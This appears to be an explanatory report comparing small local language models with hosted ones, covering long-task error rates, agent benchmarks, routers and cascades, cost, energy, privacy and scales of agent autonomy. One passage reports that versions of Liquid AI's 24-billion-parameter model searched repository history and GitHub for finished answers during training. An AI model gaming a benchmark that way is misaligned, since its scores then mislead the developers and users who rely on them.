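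Errors also aren't independent. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on 90% of tasks but gets 10% of the steps wrong on the rest. If every task has 100 steps, the model gets 99% of all steps right and completes about 90% of the tasks. When errors cluster like this, the model completes more tasks than the formula predicts, but retrying a failed task is unlikely to help.

In Liquid AI's results for Claw-Eval, a benchmark of agent tasks, LFM3 probably tends to fail the same tasks each time. Its average score was 68.6%. If that were a plain success rate and attempts were independent, the model would succeed three times in a row on about 32% of tasks, but the reported figure is 51.4%. This comparison is rough because the average may include credit for partly finished work.

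### Long tasks and model size

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could carry out a long task when they already had the plan and all the facts. Each model had a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

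They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, without letting them reason first. All but the two 4-billion-parameter models were almost perfect on the first turn. Larger models kept the total correct for significantly more turns, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. By the formula above, that is a success rate of at most about 95.5% per turn.

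The larger models still did better over a long sequence of subtasks, even though each subtask was about as simple as possible. This weakens the claim that dividing work into simple subtasks makes model size unimportant.

Accuracy also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, presumably because of the longer context. Their accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, where a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its earlier ones. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled long, correct histories almost perfectly but still showed self-conditioning.

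Self-conditioning makes the steps after a mistake less reliable. This matters only when an agent could otherwise recover, because later errors make no difference under the strict rule that one error ruins a task.

Reasoning removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Deleting old turns also reduced self-conditioning in models that didn't reason, and a harness can do this without changing the model.

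In another test, Sinha and colleagues measured how many words hosted models could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without written reasoning, even the very large DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 failed beyond six.

The task is artificial, as the researchers acknowledge, and a sensible developer would use ordinary code to keep the total. If code stores the results and sends each call only the information it needs, a small model doesn't have to carry a long history in its context. Developers can do this only when they know the steps in advance.

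### Results on multi-step benchmarks

LFM3's scores on longer tasks are high for its size, but it still fails most of them. These are Liquid AI's own figures:

| Benchmark | Type of work | LFM3-1.7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (public) | Business software | 41.3 | 15.1 |
| WebArena-Verified | Websites | 38.4 | 28.9 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (partial) | Online research | 37.0 | 38.0 |
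| EnterpriseOps-Gym | Company operations | 28.2 | 29.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 43.4 | 51.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Work on a command line | 12.9 | 18.0 |

LFM3 scores much higher on the tests of business software and websites, while Qwen scores higher on both coding tests. SWE-bench Verified deserves less weight than the other tests because Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated it as flawed in September 2026.

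A larger model from the same company shows a similar split. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026) compares Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with a Liquid model that has 24 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active. The Liquid model led on five of eight tests of tool use and agent work, although its lead on BFCL V4 was only 65.01 to 65.00. It lost on WebArena Verified, by 26.8 to 37.6, and on SWE-bench Verified, by 51.0 to 66.2. All four models compared scored low on a τ³-Bench test of banking tasks, where the Liquid model had the best score, 8%.

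Two weeks later, Liquid AI reported that LFM3-1.7B scored 38.4 on WebArena-Verified, well above the 24-billion-parameter model. Either LFM3's training suits this kind of work unusually well or the company changed something in the test. An independent run of both models with the same settings would show which.

Agents can also take shortcuts on benchmarks. During training, versions of the 24-billion-parameter model searched for finished answers in a code repository's history and on sites such as GitHub. Liquid AI then restricted their access, and says its published results come from sealed environments. The company's two comparisons show which small or medium-sized open model does best, but neither includes a hosted frontier model, so they don't measure how much worse an agent would perform without one.

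### Time horizons of hosted models

METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. In 2025, METR found that the horizon of frontier models doubled about every seven months. Sinha and colleagues cite this trend to argue that small gains per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. It estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%.

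These figures can't be converted into scores on WebArena or Terminal-Bench, because the tasks are different. They do show how quickly hosted models have improved at long tasks, mainly in software. A small model that matches last year's large model on tool calls may still be far behind this year's on a job that takes a person several hours. At its 50% horizon, even a hosted model leaves half the tasks unfinished or wrong, so someone has to check its work.

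In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the result can't show whether Mythos could manage 20-hour tasks or 60-hour ones.

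## Which work can stay local, and which needs a hosted model?

Small models can match hosted ones on single tool calls but fall behind on long tasks and coding, so many systems use both. The developer's choice of which requests stay on the device affects accuracy, cost, delay and how much of the user's data reaches a provider.

### Three ways to divide the work

The simplest method is to assign a fixed model to each place in the program that calls one. A home-automation program might always use a local model to work out which lamp the user means and a hosted one to write code. The assignment is a setting in a configuration file, so it needs no extra model and adds no delay. But it can't adapt when a normally easy job turns out to be hard.

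Before any model answers a request, a learned router predicts which one should handle it. Developers train routers on records of how well different models handled earlier requests, or on people's preferences between their answers. A router might send a question about the capital of France to a small model and a tax question to a large one. Routers can choose the wrong model because the wording of a request doesn't always show how hard it is.

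A cascade tries the small model first. Software checks the answer and passes the request to a larger model if the answer looks inadequate. For code, the check can be a set of tests. For most other answers, it is a confidence score, often calculated from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. A cascade has more information than a router because it can use the small model's answer, but the small model has to run every time, and the user waits for both models when a request goes to the larger one.

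Developers can also combine these methods, for example by using a router at one difficult call site and fixed models everywhere else.

### What a cascade costs

For two models, the expected cost of a request is:

E[C] = c_S + e × c_L

The cascade is cheaper than using the large model for everything if e < 1 − c_S/c_L, where e is the share of requests that escalate, and c_S and c_L are the costs of running the small and large models.

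Suppose the small model costs 0.1 cents per request, the large one costs 1 cent, and 30% of requests escalate. The expected cost is 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.4 cents per request, 60% less than sending every request to the large model. The cascade saves money as long as fewer than 90% of requests escalate.

A router that sent the same 30% to the large model would cost 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.37 cents, plus the cost of the router. This is slightly cheaper than the cascade because, as *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out, routing avoids paying for small-model answers that are then discarded. Some cascades measure confidence by having the small model answer several times and checking whether the answers agree. With five answers per request, the cascade's cost in the example would double to 0.8 cents, and most of the saving would disappear.

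Accuracy depends on which requests the system escalates to the large model. Suppose that out of 100 requests, the small model would answer 70 correctly and the large one 90. If the system escalates 30 requests at random, it should get about 49 + 27 = 76 right. If the check instead escalates 20 of the small model's 30 mistakes and 10 of its correct answers, and the large model gets 25 of those 30 requests right, the system gets 60 + 25 = 85 right at the same cost.

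Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derives a formula for this advantage over random escalation, averaged over every possible escalation rate. For two models it is:

gain = p_S(1 − p_S)(A_S − ½) − p_L(1 − p_L)(A_L − ½)

p_S and p_L are the accuracies of the small and large models. A_S is the probability that the confidence score is higher for a randomly chosen correct answer from the small model than for a randomly chosen wrong one, so a value of 0.5 means the score does no better than chance. A_L measures how well the same score predicts whether the large model will be right.

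A good score picks out requests that the small model gets wrong and the large model can handle. If the small model's accuracy is 0.7 and the large model's is 0.9, with an A_S of 0.8 and an A_L of 0.5, the average gain is 6.3 percentage points. If A_L is also 0.8, the gain falls to 3.6 points, because the score then mostly picks out questions that are hard for both models, and the cascade pays for many large-model calls that also return wrong answers.

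Bouchard tested cascades built from eight models on five benchmarks, with nine ways of scoring confidence. At the same budget, two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and at most 0.43 points in the rest. A system with one local model and one hosted model would therefore probably gain little from adding another in between.

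Confidence scores don't work for every model and task. In *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), token probabilities showed almost no uncertainty for both right and wrong answers, so no threshold could separate them. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) had better results when models stated their confidence in marking students' work. Compared with using only the large model, its cascades cut costs by 49% for a pair of GPT models, 76% for Claude and 81% for Gemini. These are hosted model families, so a cascade can save money without keeping any work on the device.

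*Conformal Cascade* (2026) lets the user choose an acceptable error rate instead of a confidence threshold. Software calibrated on questions with known answers works out which answers to a new request are plausible at that error rate, and escalates the request if there is more than one. This gives the threshold a clear meaning, but methods of this kind depend on new requests resembling the calibration questions.

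### Routers in 2026

Two earlier systems shaped this field. FrugalGPT, from 2023, was a cascade that learned confidence thresholds for a series of commercial models. RouteLLM, from 2024, trained a router on people's preferences to choose between a strong model and a weak one. Its developers advertised savings of more than half, but savings varied widely by task. According to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), RouteLLM's best router cut costs by a factor of about 3.7 on a conversation test, 1.5 on school mathematics and 1.4 on academic knowledge. The strong model in those tests was GPT-4, so the figures are a poor guide to current prices or models.

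*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared routing methods on the same data. In its cost test, the routers chose among 13 leading models, of which GPT-5 was the most accurate on average. The best routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5 alone, or up to 31.7% cheaper at the same accuracy.

Several routers did worse than GPT-5 alone. Two older methods, FrugalGPT and HybridLLM, did poorly at saving money without losing accuracy. OpenRouter's commercial router was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, though it chose from a different list of models. The most successful method, Avengers-Pro, groups similar requests and uses the models that did well on each group. Much of the benefit of routing may come from broad distinctions, such as between mathematics and code, which a developer could often build into the program.

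Routers have particular trouble when only a few models can answer a question. Li and colleagues ran a separate test with 20 models of about seven billion parameters each. On questions that at most three of the models answered correctly, two of the best routers got only about a quarter right.

*R2-Router* (2026) chooses both the model and the maximum length of its answer, since a strong model with a short limit can cost less than a weaker one that writes a long answer. Its developers report similar quality at a quarter to a fifth of the cost of earlier routers, but the claim needs an independent test. *LLMRouter* (2026) found that the ranking of routers changes with how much the user cares about cost. On general language tasks, RouterDC came first when only quality mattered and tenth out of eleven when cost mattered most.

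### Escalating one step of a task

Most routers choose a model once per request, but some steps of an agent's task can be harder than others. Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, gives the example of finding a meeting and moving it if its room is unavailable. Searching the calendar is easy. Picking the right meeting from several similar ones is harder, and a wrong change to the calendar has consequences.

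In Younesi's program, StepGate, a local model proposes each action and a small classifier estimates the chance that the action is wrong. The classifier uses the token probabilities, whether the arguments fit the tool's format, whether repeated attempts agree, and whether earlier steps failed. StepGate runs the action if the risk is low, has the local model try again if it is moderate, and uses a larger model if it is high. It requires more confidence for tools that change or delete something.

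The main test had 100 tasks involving calendars, email, files and search, with an average of about four steps:

| Method | Tasks completed | Actions chosen by the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Local model only | 48% | 0% |
| One choice of model per request | 57% | 30% |
| Random steps escalated | 60% | 30% |
| StepGate | 69% | 30% |
| Larger model only | 82% | 100% |

StepGate recovered more than half of the difference between the two models. Its lead over the request-level router was statistically significant, but its nine-point lead over random escalation was not (95% interval −0.6 to 18.8 points). Escalating some steps clearly helps, but it's less certain that StepGate chooses them better than random selection would.

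The "cloud" model in this experiment was a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B, which would fit on many laptops. The local model had 1.5 billion parameters. In a smaller test of single actions, a 3-billion-parameter local model scored 88.5% by itself, against 92.3% for the larger model, and routing added almost nothing. Sending steps to a much stronger hosted model might add more, but the experiment didn't test one.

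### Five call sites in a home-automation system

Fixed assignment has had a more realistic test. In *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, Panagiotis Kasnesis and colleagues studied the home-automation system Wactorz, which works with Home Assistant, a popular program for controlling household devices. Wactorz has five call sites:

| Call site | What the model has to produce | Test cases |
|---|---|---|
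| Intent | One of four labels for the type of request | 36 |
| Management | A label for a request such as listing devices or deleting an automation | 28 |
| Device control | Commands for the right devices, or an empty list if there are none | 116 |
| Planning | A specification for an automation, with real device names and schedules | 50 |
| Code | The Python code that runs the automation | 50 |

The researchers ran nine models on all 280 cases, which came from a real household and a real office. They used the system's own prompts for the first three call sites and shortened versions for planning and code. The seven local models all had 4-bit weights. These are the percentages of correct answers:

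| Model | All cases | Intent | Management | Device control | Planning | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 33.2 | 50.0 | 71.4 | 33.6 | 8.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 53.2 | 61.1 | 78.6 | 62.1 | 30.0 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 58.2 | 91.7 | 92.9 | 50.9 | 52.0 | 38.0 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 57.1 | 83.3 | 89.3 | 56.0 | 46.0 | 34.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 78.6 | 91.7 | 96.4 | 81.9 | 50.0 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 88.2 | 86.1 | 89.3 | 95.7 | 76.0 | 84.0 |
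| Gemma 4 26B | 90.7 | 91.7 | 96.4 | 94.8 | 88.0 | 80.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (hosted) | 89.6 | 80.6 | 92.9 | 93.1 | 82.0 | 94.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (hosted) | 95.4 | 94.4 | 92.9 | 99.1 | 84.0 | 100.0 |

A 4-billion-parameter model was enough to sort requests, but the models small enough for most phones did badly at planning. Larger models didn't always do better. Qwen3.5 4B was worse at device control than the 2B version, and Gemma 4 26B beat both hosted models at planning.

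To test whether the differences could be due to chance, Kasnesis and colleagues compared Gemma 4 26B with each hosted model using McNemar's test, which counts only the cases where one model was right and the other wrong. On code, Sonnet was right in all ten such cases between it and Gemma. If each model were equally likely to be right in these cases, a result that lopsided would happen only 2 × (½)¹⁰, or about 0.2%, of the time. Haiku was right in eight of its nine such cases with Gemma, and a split at least that uneven would happen 3.9% of the time.

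No other call site showed a statistically significant difference, but that doesn't mean the models were equally good. On device control, Sonnet won all five disagreements. Equally good models would produce a split that lopsided 6.3% of the time, so even a 5–0 result can't pass the usual 5% threshold. With ten comparisons, one result at 3.9% also isn't very surprising. The gap between Gemma and Sonnet on code is the best-supported finding.

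That gap came mostly from a few of Wactorz's own functions. Gemma 4 26B matched the hosted models on tasks that needed ordinary Python, but it often misused the functions for subscribing to device messages or running code at intervals, even though the prompt explained them with correct and incorrect examples. Simplifying these functions, or fine-tuning the model on them, might therefore close much of the gap without a larger model.

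### Acting on the wrong device

The overall score for device control hides an important difference between possible and impossible requests. Of the 116 requests, 77 were possible. The other 39 named a device the site didn't have, so the correct response was an empty list. The prompt told the models never to substitute another device and warned that acting on the wrong one was "far worse than doing nothing".

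Gemma 4 E2B issued commands for 34 of the 39 impossible requests (87.2%), and Qwen3.5 2B acted on two-thirds of them. A model with this fault might turn off a lamp when asked to turn off a television in a house without one.

Qwen3.5 0.8B returned an empty list for all 116 requests, so it never acted on an impossible one. Measuring only unwanted actions would give it a perfect safety score, even though it completed none of the possible requests. Qwen3.5 4B had a milder form of this problem, returning an empty list for 56 of the 77 possible requests. Its overall score of 50.9% was fairly similar to the 56.0% of Gemma 4 E2B, which had the opposite problem of acting when it shouldn't have.

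Constrained decoding, which restricts a model's output to a valid format, wouldn't have fixed this. Of the 70 commands the models issued in response to impossible requests, 53 named a real device in the building, so software that only checks whether a device exists would have let those 53 through. Before a developer connects a small model to a door lock, it is useful to measure separately how often the model acts when it should and when it shouldn't. A larger local model can do much better on both measures, as Gemma 4 12B's score of 95.7% shows.

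### Hosting only planning and code

Device control was also where most of the money went. Every device-control prompt included the full list of devices, about 28,000 tokens, and this one call site accounted for 81% of the bill when Sonnet handled everything. Local models were already good at this job, so moving it off the hosted service saved a lot for a small loss of accuracy:

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Hosted cost for 280 cases |
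|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 for everything | 95.4% | $12.13 |
| Haiku 4.5 for everything | 89.6% | $3.06 |
| Sonnet 5 for planning and code, local models for the rest | 93.9% | $2.15 |
| Haiku 4.5 for planning and code, local models for the rest | 92.5% | $0.56 |
| Best local model for each call site | 91.8% | $0 |
| Gemma 4 26B for everything | 90.7% | $0 |

The researchers picked the best local model for each call site using the same 280 cases, so the mixed arrangements may do slightly worse on new requests. Using several local models beat using Gemma 4 26B alone by only about three cases.

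They then tested three arrangements on a running system in one building: hosting everything, hosting only planning and code, and running everything locally. A person counted each of 46 requests as a success if it had the intended effect, changed nothing else and produced a truthful reply. Excluding three requests that ran into faults outside the models, 39 of 43 succeeded with everything hosted. The same number succeeded with only planning and code hosted, and spending fell from $2.47 to $0.70. With everything local, 35 succeeded. Including the three requests, the scores were 40 out of 46 with everything hosted, 39 with only planning and code hosted, and 36 with everything local.

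A trial this small can't rule out a modest difference between full and partial hosting. One person did all the judging and knew which arrangement was in use. But the results fit the offline test. Moving device control to a local model lowered performance by about four percentage points in that test and led to the loss of one case in 26 in the trial.

The hosted models made some mistakes that the local ones avoided. In one case, the user asked for the living-room lights to come on when the door opened. The fully hosted system turned on every light in the house, while the other setups correctly replied that the room had no door sensor.

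The $0 in the table leaves out the computer and its electricity. The researchers ran the local models on an Nvidia DGX Spark with 128 GB of memory, far more than a typical home computer has. If a suitable machine costs $4,000, replacing Haiku at about 1.1 cents per call would pay for it after roughly 370,000 calls, or ten years at 100 calls a day. Replacing Sonnet, at 4.3 cents per call, would take about two and a half years at the same rate. If the machine used 30 watts when idle, a year of idling would add about $79 at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. For one household, saving money is a weak reason to buy such a machine, though the calculation changes if the family already owns one or an office shares it.

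Local models were also slower at device control. Gemma 4 26B took an average of 10.1 seconds and the 12B version took 14.0, compared with 3.2 for Sonnet. Part of the delay may be avoidable, because Wactorz puts the list of devices after the user's request, so the model has to process the whole list again each time. If the list came first, the software could reuse the key-value cache for it, which might also lower what a hosted provider charges.

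### How many ordinary questions a local model can answer

Saad-Falcon and colleagues asked more broadly how many of people's queries to hosted models could be handled locally. They used about 500,000 real ChatGPT prompts, 500,000 reasoning questions and 38,500 questions from two academic tests, all without follow-ups. For the ChatGPT prompts, they counted a local model's answer as a success if a judging model rated it at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model.

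The study's headline result is that local models could handle 88.7% of queries. This figure assumes that the system always picks the best of more than 20 local models for each query. Single models did much worse:

| Model | Average share of queries handled |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.4% |
| Best local model for each query | 88.7% |

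The study counts GPT-OSS-120B as local, but it needs a computer with about as much memory as the DGX Spark. For someone with an ordinary laptop, the first three rows are a better guide.

No real router could reach 88.7% with these models, because it would have to know in advance which model would be right. Treating a query as handled if any model succeeds also counts lucky guesses as successes. On one of the academic tests, which has ten options per question, at least one of 20 models guessing at random would be right 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). The real models weren't guessing at random, but adding another model, even a poor one, would still tend to raise the 88.7% figure.

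The paper also gives two different figures for the share of reasoning questions that at least one local model could answer, 88.3% in its main results and 63.0% in an appendix table. With the lower figure, a simple average of the four sets of questions would be about 83%.

The difference between types of question is probably more reliable than the headline figure. The best single local model handled 88.9% of the ChatGPT prompts but only 64.9% of the reasoning questions. Coverage was above 93% in creative fields and about 60% in architecture and engineering. Local models have improved quickly. The best one in 2023 handled 23.2% of queries on the hardware of the time, compared with 71.3% for the best in 2025.

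### Energy

The study's main measure, intelligence per watt, is average accuracy divided by average power. The study also reports accuracy per joule, which is accuracy divided by the energy used for a query. Energy is power multiplied by time, so the two measures can rank machines differently.

An appendix on agents shows how. The researchers ran an open model, MiniMax-M2.5, on 80 command-line tasks, using an Apple M4 Max desktop and a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips:

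| | M4 Max | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.5% | 39.7% |
| Average power | 295 W | 1,151 W |
| Time per query | 22.3 s | 2.0 s |
| Energy per query | 6.6 kJ | 2.3 kJ |
| Accuracy per watt | 0.00127 | 0.00035 |
| Accuracy per joule | 0.000057 | 0.000173 |

The Mac has nearly four times the accuracy per watt because it draws little power, but it runs for so long that it uses almost three times as much energy. Energy is the better measure for electricity bills and carbon emissions, while power matters for a device that could overheat.

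On 165 general tasks that required tools, the same model scored 14.2% on the Mac and 16.4% on the server. Compressing an open model and running it on a desktop computer therefore lowered its score by about two percentage points on both tests. The appendix doesn't include a proprietary frontier model, so it doesn't show whether a local agent could replace one. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check.

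When handling one request at a time, the data-centre chips were more efficient by both measures. Nvidia's B200 delivered 1.6 to 2.3 times as much accuracy per joule as the M4 Max with identical models, and a specialised chip from SambaNova delivered up to 7.4 times as much. Batching 64 requests multiplied the B200's accuracy per joule by another 11 to 20. With Qwen3-8B, the batched B200 was about 28 times as efficient as the M4 Max.

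A phone uses less energy than the Mac but takes much longer. With Qwen3-4B, an iPhone 16 Pro used about 350 joules per query and took 37 seconds, while the Mac used 840 joules and took 3.5 seconds. The phone's answers were also less accurate, at 38.0% compared with 44.5% on the Mac.

The study nevertheless concludes that combining local and hosted models could cut energy, computation and cost by 60% to 80%. It simulated a day with 80.2 million queries. A router sent each query either to one of four small models on an M4 Max or to Qwen3-235B on a data-centre chip that handled 16 requests at once. Compared with sending everything to the large model, the savings were:

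| Router | Energy | Computation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 80.4% | 77.3% | 73.8% |
| 80% accurate | 64.3% | 61.8% | 59.0% |
| 60% accurate | 48.4% | 46.7% | 44.5% |

In the simulation, every misrouted query falls back to the large model, so a mistake wastes energy but never produces a bad answer. A real router would also send some hard questions to a small model, and the user might not notice a wrong answer.

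The savings come mainly from using smaller models, as the researchers acknowledge, and a provider could run the same models in a data centre. The simulation didn't include that option, but the batching results suggest it would use even less energy. The cost figures are based on online prices for hosted models, with Qwen3-4B listed as free, and don't include the price of a Mac. Overall, the results are good evidence for using small models, but not for running them at home to save energy.

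### What leaves the device

Privacy is a stronger reason to keep work local, although a local agent's tools may still send out search terms, messages or files.

An ordinary hosted model's provider receives the whole prompt. For an agent, that includes the results of earlier tool calls as well as the user's request, so asking about one email may also send the provider several others. Encryption protects the prompt on its way to the server, but the server has to decrypt it to run the model. The provider's policies and the user's settings determine what happens to the prompt afterwards.

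Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Confidential Inference, the two services in the plan for the new Siri, are meant to reduce how much users have to trust those policies. The prompt still goes to a server, but the server's hardware and software are supposed to prevent even its operator from reading the data.

| Arrangement | What leaves the device | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Local model, offline | Nothing | Only people with access to the device |
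| Local model with online tools | Whatever the tools send | The services behind the tools |
| Local model that escalates some steps | The escalated steps and their context | The hosted model's provider |
| Ordinary hosted model | Every prompt, with any files and tool results | The provider, subject to its policies |
| Apple's or Google's protected service | The prompt and its context | Nobody outside the protected system, if the protections work |

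A system that mixes local and hosted models can reveal more data than its share of local calls suggests. In Wactorz, the planning and device-control prompts both contain the list of devices in the building. Using a hosted model only for planning and code cuts the bill by about three-quarters, but the provider still receives the whole list the first time someone asks for an automation.

Developers can limit this by sending only what the larger model needs. StepGate sends a summary of the task, the relevant tool descriptions and selected results instead of the full history. In Younesi's test of single actions, it sent an average of 134.5 tokens per task off the device, compared with 475 when the larger model did everything. Most of that reduction came from sending fewer steps to the larger model. Token counts don't measure sensitivity, since a diagnosis or a password may take up only a few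 tokens.

Routers and cascades usually choose a model based on difficulty and cost, but a difficult question can also be very private. A small local model may handle a request for a pasta recipe but escalate a question about an unusual combination of medicines to a hosted model. A developer who wants health information to stay on the phone has to add a separate rule, and the user then gets the small model's answer even when its confidence is low.

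## How much autonomy do agents have?

An agent's autonomy is the extent to which it acts without a person directing or approving its steps. Someone has to decide how much autonomy to allow, whichever model the agent uses. Capability is how well the agent can do a task, and permission is the set of tools and accounts it can use. The three can vary separately, so even an agent with a weak model can run with no supervision.

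### One agent in three settings

The calendar agent that moved the budget meeting could run in any of these settings, with the same model and the same three tools:

| Setting | What happens when a meeting has to move | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | The agent shows the user each tool call and waits for approval | Low |
| Ask before changes | The agent searches the calendar freely but asks before it moves a meeting or sends a message | Medium |
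| Run overnight | A timer starts the agent at 2 am. It fixes any clashes and messages the participants, and the user reads a log in the morning | High |

The model is equally good at finding the right meeting in all three settings, but a mistake the user could catch in the first would reach colleagues' inboxes in the third.

Removing the agent's `send_message` tool would reduce its permissions but not its autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can use only a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day. Another agent might have many tools but keep stopping to ask for feedback.

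Some researchers define autonomy differently. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes a definition from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, under which an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own observations and learning. A fixed program that files invoices all night without supervision would have very little autonomy in this sense. The definition based on supervision is more useful for deciding how to oversee an agent, because it shows whether anyone could notice a mistake.

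### Five roles for the user

Engineers have ranked automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely, and compares it with the levels now used for self-driving cars. For AI agents, the framework adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, which describe the user's role:

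| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Helps on request while the user plans the work | Directs every step |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and works on its own part | Edits the plan or takes over the agent's work |
| L3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice and preferences | Pauses the agent or requests changes, but can't take over |
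| L4 | Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approves, refuses or supplies something such as a password |
| L5 | Observer | Makes every decision | Reads the log or switches the agent off |

Feng and colleagues show how one agent could handle the same request at each level of autonomy. The user wants a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy. At L1, the user decides what to read and the agent suggests searches. At L3, the agent asks what the user wants from the report. At L4, it chooses a casual format with bullet points and asks only for a yes or no. At L5, it delivers the finished report.

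The levels combine how often the agent consults the user with what the user can do about its work, and an agent can match a different level on each. Some coding agents have a setting that approves every action automatically, so they rarely have to consult the user, as at L5. But the user can still interrupt them at any moment and give new instructions, as at L3.

Feng and colleagues propose an assisted evaluation to find an agent's level. A tester runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If the agent reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as L5. Otherwise, the tester repeats the tasks with more and more involvement, starting with simple approvals, until the agent succeeds. This procedure partly undoes the separation of autonomy from capability, because a less capable agent will need more help and get a lower level even if its developer designed it to run alone.

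### Four dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat autonomy as one of four properties, each with a scale from 0 to 5:

- Autonomy (A) is the ability to act without outside direction or control.
- Efficacy (E) is how much the agent can affect its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter.
- Goal complexity (GC) runs from one simple aim to many subgoals that the agent has to balance and put in order.
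- Generality (G) is the range of tasks the agent can do.

One grid sets an agent's efficacy level by its influence and its environment. An agent with limited influence is rated E.1 in a simulation, E.2 if it acts on the world through people and E.3 if it acts on physical objects. Each step up in influence raises the level by one.

In their examples, a Waymo self-driving car rates A.4 for autonomy and E.4 for efficacy but G.2 for generality. ChatGPT-3.5 is more general (G.3) but has less autonomy (A.2) and less effect on the world (E.2).

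Both schemes can be applied to a phone command model such as FunctionGemma, a coding agent that asks before running risky commands, and a shopping agent that waits in the background for a price to fall:

| | Phone command model | Coding agent | Background shopping agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's role | L1, operator | L4, approver | L4 if it asks before paying, close to L5 if it doesn't |
| Autonomy | A.1 | A.3 | A.3 if it asks before paying, A.4 if it doesn't |
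| Efficacy | E.2 | E.3 | E.2 or E.3 |
| Goal complexity | GC.1 | GC.4 | GC.2 |
| Generality | G.2 | G.3 | G.2 |

The coding agent's four ratings are those Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, the closest of their examples. The other ratings are judgements based on the published definitions.

Feng and colleagues' scale rates the shopping agent as at least as autonomous as the coding agent. But the four dimensions show that the coding agent pursues much more complex goals over a wider range of tasks, so it could go wrong in more ways.

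The two schemes also respond differently to a change of settings. If the user makes the coding agent ask before every command, its level on Feng and colleagues' scale falls. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale it may stay at A.3, because they define that level by the ability to perform most tasks independently, which the setting doesn't change. They recognise that a new deployment can alter an agent's profile, but their definitions don't make clear how much an approval setting should count.

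Online purchases are hard to place on the efficacy grid. An agent affects the world only through people in what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call a mediated environment, while it handles objects in a physical one. A shopping agent spends money without going through a person, but it doesn't handle objects, so it could rate either E.2 or E.3.

Levels from different scales are also easy to confuse. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces one scale in which the AI is a "consultant" at level 2 and another, by Feng and colleagues, in which the user is the consultant at level 3. The phrase "level 3 autonomy" therefore means little without the name of the scale.

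### The AI Agent Index

The most detailed survey of agents on the market is by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They screened 95 candidates and documented 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025, using Feng and colleagues' levels:

| Type of agent | Number | Typical autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | L1–L3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | L4–L5 |
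| Business platforms, while someone sets up an agent | 13 | L1–L2 |
| The same platforms, once the agent is running | | Often L3–L5 |

One product can cover several levels. ChatGPT Agent ranges from L2 to L4 and asks for approval before sensitive steps such as making a payment. Perplexity's Comet browser operates at L4 to L5 and gives the user little chance to step in once it starts. Agents on HubSpot's business platform need approval by default, but an agent that starts when a customer record changes can run without it.

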